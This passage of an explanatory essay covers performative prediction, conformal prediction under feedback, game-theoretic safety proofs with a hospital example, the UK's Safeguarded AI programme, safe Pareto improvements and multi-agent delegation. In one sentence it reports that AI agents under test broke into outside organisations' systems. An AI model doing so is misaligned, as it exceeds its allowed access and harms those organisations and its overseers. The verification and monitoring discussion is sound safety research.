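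Some responses leave no stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one exists if the loss is convex and continuous, the set of models is bounded and closed, and ε is finite, however large. If the response jumps, ε may not be finite. In another version of the illustration, hospitals treat the same patients and rely on one another's checks. They all drop their checks if the forecast share of hospitals dropping them is below 1/2, and all keep them otherwise. No forecast is then right, so "every stable forecast is safe" is vacuously true. Retraining on the latest data makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1.

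Jumps like this occur in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites a study of Wisconsin schools, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. The actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. The sensitivity condition can still hold, though, if a small change in the model moves few students across the cutoff.

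Farina and Perdomo need no condition on how people respond to predictions, because they let the owner randomise over models. A mixture of models is stable if no single fixed model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. They prove that if the owner uses any no-regret learning method and then draws at random from all the models deployed so far, the mixture is stable up to the average regret. On the data that actually arrived, the average loss of any fixed model can be lower than that of the deployed models by at most the average regret. The actual data differ from the expected data only by chance, and these differences cancel in expectation.

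Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest, is such a method when the loss is strongly convex. For the hospital forecasts, the bound on the average advantage of any fixed forecast after T rounds is (ln T + 1)/T, or about 0.056 after 100 rounds. In the version with no stable forecast, the forecasts run 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on, approaching 1/2. But the hospitals keep alternating between all keeping and all dropping their checks, so the safety property fails in every other round.

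This guarantee covers every possible response, but only for the mixture that learning produces, and only on average. Mixtures also allow outcomes that can't occur under a single stable model. In the earlier case, 20% of hospitals always drop their checks, 20% always keep them, and 1/2 is the only stable forecast. If the forecaster publishes 0 in half the rounds and 1 in the other half, the average loss is 0.2. No fixed forecast would do better than 0.25 on the same data, so the mixture is stable, yet 80% of hospitals drop their checks in half the rounds. A forecaster who retrains on all past data would settle near 1/2, but the no-regret condition alone doesn't ensure that. Coarse correlated equilibria allow more outcomes than Nash equilibria for the same reason.

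The result extends to several owners whose models affect the same population, such as competing navigation apps. Earlier work required the square root of the sum of their squared ρ values to be below 1. If each owner's ρ is 0.5, that condition fails with four or more owners. Farina and Perdomo require only that each owner learns without regret. They also prove a similar result for data that depend on the whole history of deployed models. They leave open when stable solutions are also optimal, and note that a stable solution can have the highest loss of all.

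### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction uses a model to produce a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a stated probability, say 90%, without assuming a particular distribution. The analyst takes data the model hasn't seen, scores how unusual each true outcome is under the model, and finds a limit that about 90% of the scores don't exceed. The prediction set for a new case contains every outcome with a score up to that limit. The guarantee requires the new case to come from the same distribution as the unseen data, which fails if publishing the sets changes people's behaviour.

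Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, aim for prediction sets with 90% coverage on the data that a stable model produces. Let s be the most that the probability of any event can change per unit of change in the model. If the owner retrains until the model is within a distance d of a stable one and then calibrates the prediction sets on fresh data, coverage at the stable model is at least 90% minus s × d. With s = 0.9 and d = 0.05, this lower bound is 85.5%.

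If s is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both coverage and informative sets in every such environment. The proof uses two environments. In the first, each hospital drops its check with a probability slightly above the forecast, and in the second, slightly below it. At any forecast, the two probabilities are so close that no method can distinguish the environments using the available data. But the only stable forecast is close to 1 in the first environment and close to 0 in the second, so a 90% set that excludes either outcome must contain only "drops" in the first and only "keeps" in the second. Any method must therefore sometimes give the wrong set or an uninformative one that contains both outcomes. A particular environment with s above 1 may still be manageable, but the analyst needs to know more about it than the value of s.

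When s is below 1, coverage is possible but needs about 1/(1 − s)² times as much data, which is 4 times as much for s = 0.5 and 100 times as much for s = 0.9. The factor is squared because feedback multiplies errors by up to 1/(1 − s), and cutting a statistical error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many observations. Mahrous and Di Pietro fitted a line to simulation results and estimated that coming within two points of the target takes a sample of about 200 without feedback and 1,300 at s = 0.7. They also used real credit data to simulate borrowers who adjust their reported features in response to a credit model. As the adjustments grew, sets calibrated on old data fell well below 90% coverage, while their method stayed close to 90% by giving wider sets.

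This guarantee covers the one stable model that retraining approaches, and it holds on average over the whole population. Mahrous and Di Pietro contrast it with a 2025 method by Daniel Csillag and co-authors, whose prediction sets remain valid under the population's worst strategic response. Those sets don't depend on any equilibrium, but they can be much wider than necessary if the system settles. Another 2025 method, by Victor Li and co-authors, keeps a chosen measure of loss below a limit at every step of retraining, so it also protects people while the system is settling, but it doesn't produce prediction sets.

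Suppose 20% of hospitals always drop their checks and 20% always keep them. The share that drops them is 50% at the stable forecast, but it could be anything from 20% to 80% if the other hospitals may respond in any way. To keep the share below 60% under every response, a regulator would need more than 40% of hospitals to keep their checks whatever the forecast, for example because their licences require it. The regulator would then not need to know the response curve, the forecaster's method or the starting point.

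## What would a proof for an AI system deployed among people require?

The results so far concern the people in a system. A safety proof for an AI system that works among people must also cover the AI. One plan for such proofs, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

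*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing can't replace such a proof, partly because people's behavior can change after the tests. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them, and that estimate may no longer hold.

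### How people enter the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret, because such a model would itself be a generally intelligent AI. They propose that the world model instead give each person a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities. The verifier then checks that the specification holds for every combination of these behaviours.

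This is an "every" claim like those in game theory, and a solution concept is one way to draw up the lists. If the lists contain everything the two hospitals could do, they allow "both drop", and the proof fails. Shortening the lists requires an assumption about how the hospitals choose. Rationalizable behaviour fits the proposal well because it gives each hospital its own list. Equilibria need an extra condition linking the lists, because whether A's choice is part of an equilibrium depends on what B does.

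Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. A model can include its own uncertainty. Every safety strategy relies on assumptions, and a world model makes its own explicit. Finally, if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. I find this last reply weaker for social systems, where an AI could succeed by talking people into the equilibrium it wants without being able to predict which one they would have reached on their own. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research aim and notes that they remain challenging to construct.

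### What the UK programme is building

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work of this kind through its *Safeguarded AI* programme. According to the programme's page, it has £59m, Dalrymple launched it and is now its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann directs it. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI can do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

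In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for changing the programme. AI advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18m from fine-tuning models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers also became less likely. ARIA has since dropped a planned call for projects on systems that combine software with physical processes, and it now funds eight cybersecurity projects. The programme ends in late 2027.

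Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because a proof about software can cover everything an attacker might do within stated limits, without predicting what the attacker will do. Models of epidemics and economies are harder to verify, and Ammann suggests that verification there may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

Ammann also treats the choice of specification as an open problem, since it involves deciding which risks people will accept. The programme's interests include ways for those affected to deliberate about these risks and methods for combining their preferences. Any such method is itself a mechanism, so it could also have bad equilibria.

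### The claim in full

Let π be the AI system as deployed, together with the rules around it. Let Θ be the identified set, which contains all the parameter values that fit the data, and let S(θ, π) be the set of behaviours that the chosen solution concept allows when the true parameters are θ. The claim to prove is:

For every θ in Θ, S(θ, π) is not empty, and the safety property φ holds for every behaviour b in S(θ, π).

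S depends on π because people respond to the system. If the owner retrains the system on data from its use, π changes too. A proof that covers only performatively stable versions leaves out the versions people use before retraining reaches a stable one.

### The proof for two hospitals

In the hospital illustration, suppose the regulator knows the payoffs only roughly. A hospital that drops the human check gets a payoff between 1.8 and 2.2. A hospital that keeps it gets between 2.5 and 3.5 if the other hospital also keeps its own, and 0 otherwise. A hospital that intends to keep its check fails to do so up to 10% of the time, independently of the other hospital's mistakes. The safety property is that both checks are missing at most 1% of the time.

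Without intervention, "both drop" is an equilibrium for every payoff in these ranges, so the claim is false. Now suppose the regulator pays only hospital A a subsidy of 2.3 for keeping its check.

1. Keeping pays A at least 2.3, even if B drops its check, and dropping pays at most 2.2. So A intends to keep its check, whatever it believes about B.
2. A's check is therefore missing at most 10% of the time. Keeping pays B at least 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 on average, and dropping pays at most 2.2, so B intends to keep its check too.
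3. Both checks are missing only when both hospitals make a mistake, which happens at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time.

Each of the first two steps is a round of deletion, so the proof covers all rationalizable behaviour and therefore every Nash and correlated equilibrium. It also covers coarse correlated equilibria, because each hospital has only two options. "Both intend to keep" is an equilibrium, so the claim isn't vacuously true. The third step is a standard calculation for redundant safeguards, which Dalrymple and colleagues also use as an example.

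B's choice is the weak point, because in the worst case B gains only 0.05 more from keeping its check than from dropping it. B would keep its check as long as A's is missing less than 12% of the time, since 0.88 × 2.5 = 2.2. If the regulator also paid B 0.5 for keeping its check, that limit would rise to 32%.

### Premises that could fail

| Premise | How it could fail | Both checks missing, at most |
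| --- | --- | --- |
| the hospitals' mistakes are independent | a shared staff shortage affects both | 10% |
| A's check is missing less than 12% of the time | the rate rises to 15%, and B drops its check | 15% |
| B knows about the subsidy and expects A to respond to it | B thinks only one step ahead | 10% |
| keeping together pays at least 2.5 | it pays 2.4, and B drops its check | 10% |
| dropping pays less than the subsidy | savings on staff raise its payoff to 2.4 | 100% |
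| A can earn the subsidy only with a real check | A's clinicians approve everything unread | 100% |

As long as A runs its check, a single failed premise raises the bound to 10% or 15%, but if A stops running it, no guarantee is left. The regulator should therefore put most of its effort into auditing A's check and how much A would save by dropping it.

The proof also assumes the payoff ranges. A record of hospitals keeping their checks for years can't establish these ranges, so they would have to come from something like the hospitals' accounts. Publishing the proof could make the ranges wrong. If insurers read that the arrangement is safe and cut premiums for hospitals without checks, dropping the checks becomes more profitable, and the payoffs may move outside the ranges. As long as the ranges hold, publication can't steer the hospitals to an unsafe equilibrium, because there isn't one.

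The property being proved may be too weak. Each hospital can run without its check on 10% of days, and at least one of them does so on up to 19% of days. If patients depend on their own hospital's check, the 1% figure is the wrong one to prove.

### Improving on a default without predicting it

Another kind of guarantee holds however an equilibrium is chosen, but it guarantees only an improvement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that want the same desert. Each asks a commission to decide whether to demand it with an army or hold back. If both demand it, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

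The countries' parliaments don't know which equilibrium the commissions will play. But they can agree to tell the commissions to leave the armies at home, decide only whether a political leader should demand the desert, and treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3. The commissions then face the same payoffs as before. If they play both games the same way, their demands clash exactly when the countries would have gone to war, but each country now gets 1 instead of −3.

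Such a change is called a safe Pareto improvement, because nobody is worse off however the game is played. The argument assumes that players ignore strictly dominated options and that they play isomorphic games the same way. Two games are isomorphic if each player's payoffs in one are a rescaled version of those in the other. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* also proves that deciding whether such an improvement exists is NP-complete.

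*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) lets an outsider with its own preferences compare games in this way. The paper presents the method as a complement to judging games by their best or worst equilibrium.

In the hospital illustration, a regulator could replace "drop the check" with "use a remote review service", which catches half of the dangerous recommendations. If the service leaves the hospitals' payoffs unchanged, they should choose it exactly when they would have dropped their checks. Patients are then at least as safe as before, whichever equilibrium the hospitals play. But if both choose the service, half of the dangerous recommendations still get through. Whether the hospitals meet a fixed safety limit therefore still depends on the equilibrium, so this doesn't prove φ.

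*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) widens the set of games that allow such improvements. The players first play a symbolic version of the game and commit to acting on its result. In one example, two drivers can each dare or swerve. They get −9 each if both dare and 3 each if both swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1.

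The drivers commit to real actions that always give them a total of 6, such as one daring and the other swerving. They then make payments that leave each with the payoff from the symbolic game. If both dare in that game, this leaves a surplus of 6 − (−18) = 24, and the drivers sell the right to that surplus to an outsider in advance. A buyer who expects each driver to dare with probability 1/6, as in the mixed equilibrium, would pay up to 24/36 = 2/3. The drivers split this sum and both gain however they play, so only the buyer needs to predict what they will do.

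If the commitments hold, the drivers never crash, so the method guarantees a safety property in this case. It requires enforceable commitments and a way to turn harm into money. Hospitals can't turn harm into money on behalf of patients. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements through commitments that others can verify afterwards.

Players must also agree on which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on random two-player games suggest that allowing payments makes this bargaining harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, warns in its research agenda that parties may insist on incompatible improvements, and that a party may bargain more aggressively once conflict is less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) constructs programs that renegotiate whenever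 their original strategies would lead to an inefficient outcome. According to the agenda, the paper gives conditions under which each party would choose to take part. These include assumptions about how parties who refuse will behave, and each party's ability to verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments.

### When every AI does what its owner wants

The countries' commissions could be AI agents. Proving separately that each agent does what its owner wants isn't enough to establish that they are safe together, as *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) shows. In its example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a coast road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast road.

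The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium both take it and get 3 each. If they took different roads, they would average 4. So even if each car had exactly its passenger's preferences, the passengers would do worse than they could. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss in the only equilibrium can be arbitrarily large even when every agent shares its owner's preferences and responds optimally.

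Cooperation between agents is measured separately from owners' control over their own agents. A safety case for one company's agent can establish that the company controls it, but cooperation also depends on other companies' agents. Proving cooperation in every equilibrium requires a model of all the agents.

### Options the model leaves out

A proof covers only the options in the model. In the hospital illustration, suppose A can have its clinicians approve every recommendation unread and still collect the subsidy. Unread approval then pays A 2.3 more than dropping the check did before the subsidy. A genuine check also pays 2.3 more than before, so the subsidy no longer affects A's choice between them, and the equilibrium in which nobody reviews anything returns.

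AI systems can also find options that their designers left out. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into outside organisations' systems.

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every potential effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate what could happen. They also want the verifier to approve every output before it can affect the world. This limits what the AI can do, so the analyst doesn't have to anticipate every plan it might come up with. A hospital's actions aren't checked this way, so the best an analyst can do there is add every cheap way of faking compliance to the model and repeat the proof.

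### People who adapt

Payoffs, habits and technology change after deployment, so a model that fits today may not fit next year. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe for n steps meets its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is a day and ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 69% after a year.

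They suggest monitoring whether the model's assumptions still hold, switching to a backup system if they fail, and approving systems only for limited periods. In the hospital example, a regulator could monitor how often A's check is missing. But if the true rate is 10% and the regulator gets one observation a day, the 12% limit is two standard errors away only after about 900 days. With a limit of 32%, this takes about eight days. Assumptions are therefore much easier to monitor when the proof leaves a wide margin.

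Monitoring the safety property can also reveal a failure too late. By the time the regulator sees that both hospitals have dropped their checks, patients are already at risk, and neither hospital has a reason to switch back. It is better to monitor the proof's premises, such as A's error rate and how much a hospital gains by dropping its checks.

### Guarantees too weak to use

The hospital proof still allows both checks to be missing on nearly four days a year. Lists of behaviour wide enough to be credible may give even weaker bounds.

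Dalrymple and colleagues argue for a portfolio of methods, including partial guarantees such as remote off switches, sensors that reveal tampering, and DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Most of these are useful because they work whatever people do. Withholding each recommendation until a clinician signs it would give the hospitals a similar guarantee, though a signature doesn't show that the clinician has read the recommendation.

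A game-theoretic bound can then be one layer among several. If an independent remote review fails 10% of the time, the chance that all three safeguards are missing is at most 0.1%. But a power cut that disables all three for two days a year would by itself raise that chance to about 0.5%, and adding safeguards that rely on the same power supply wouldn't lower it.
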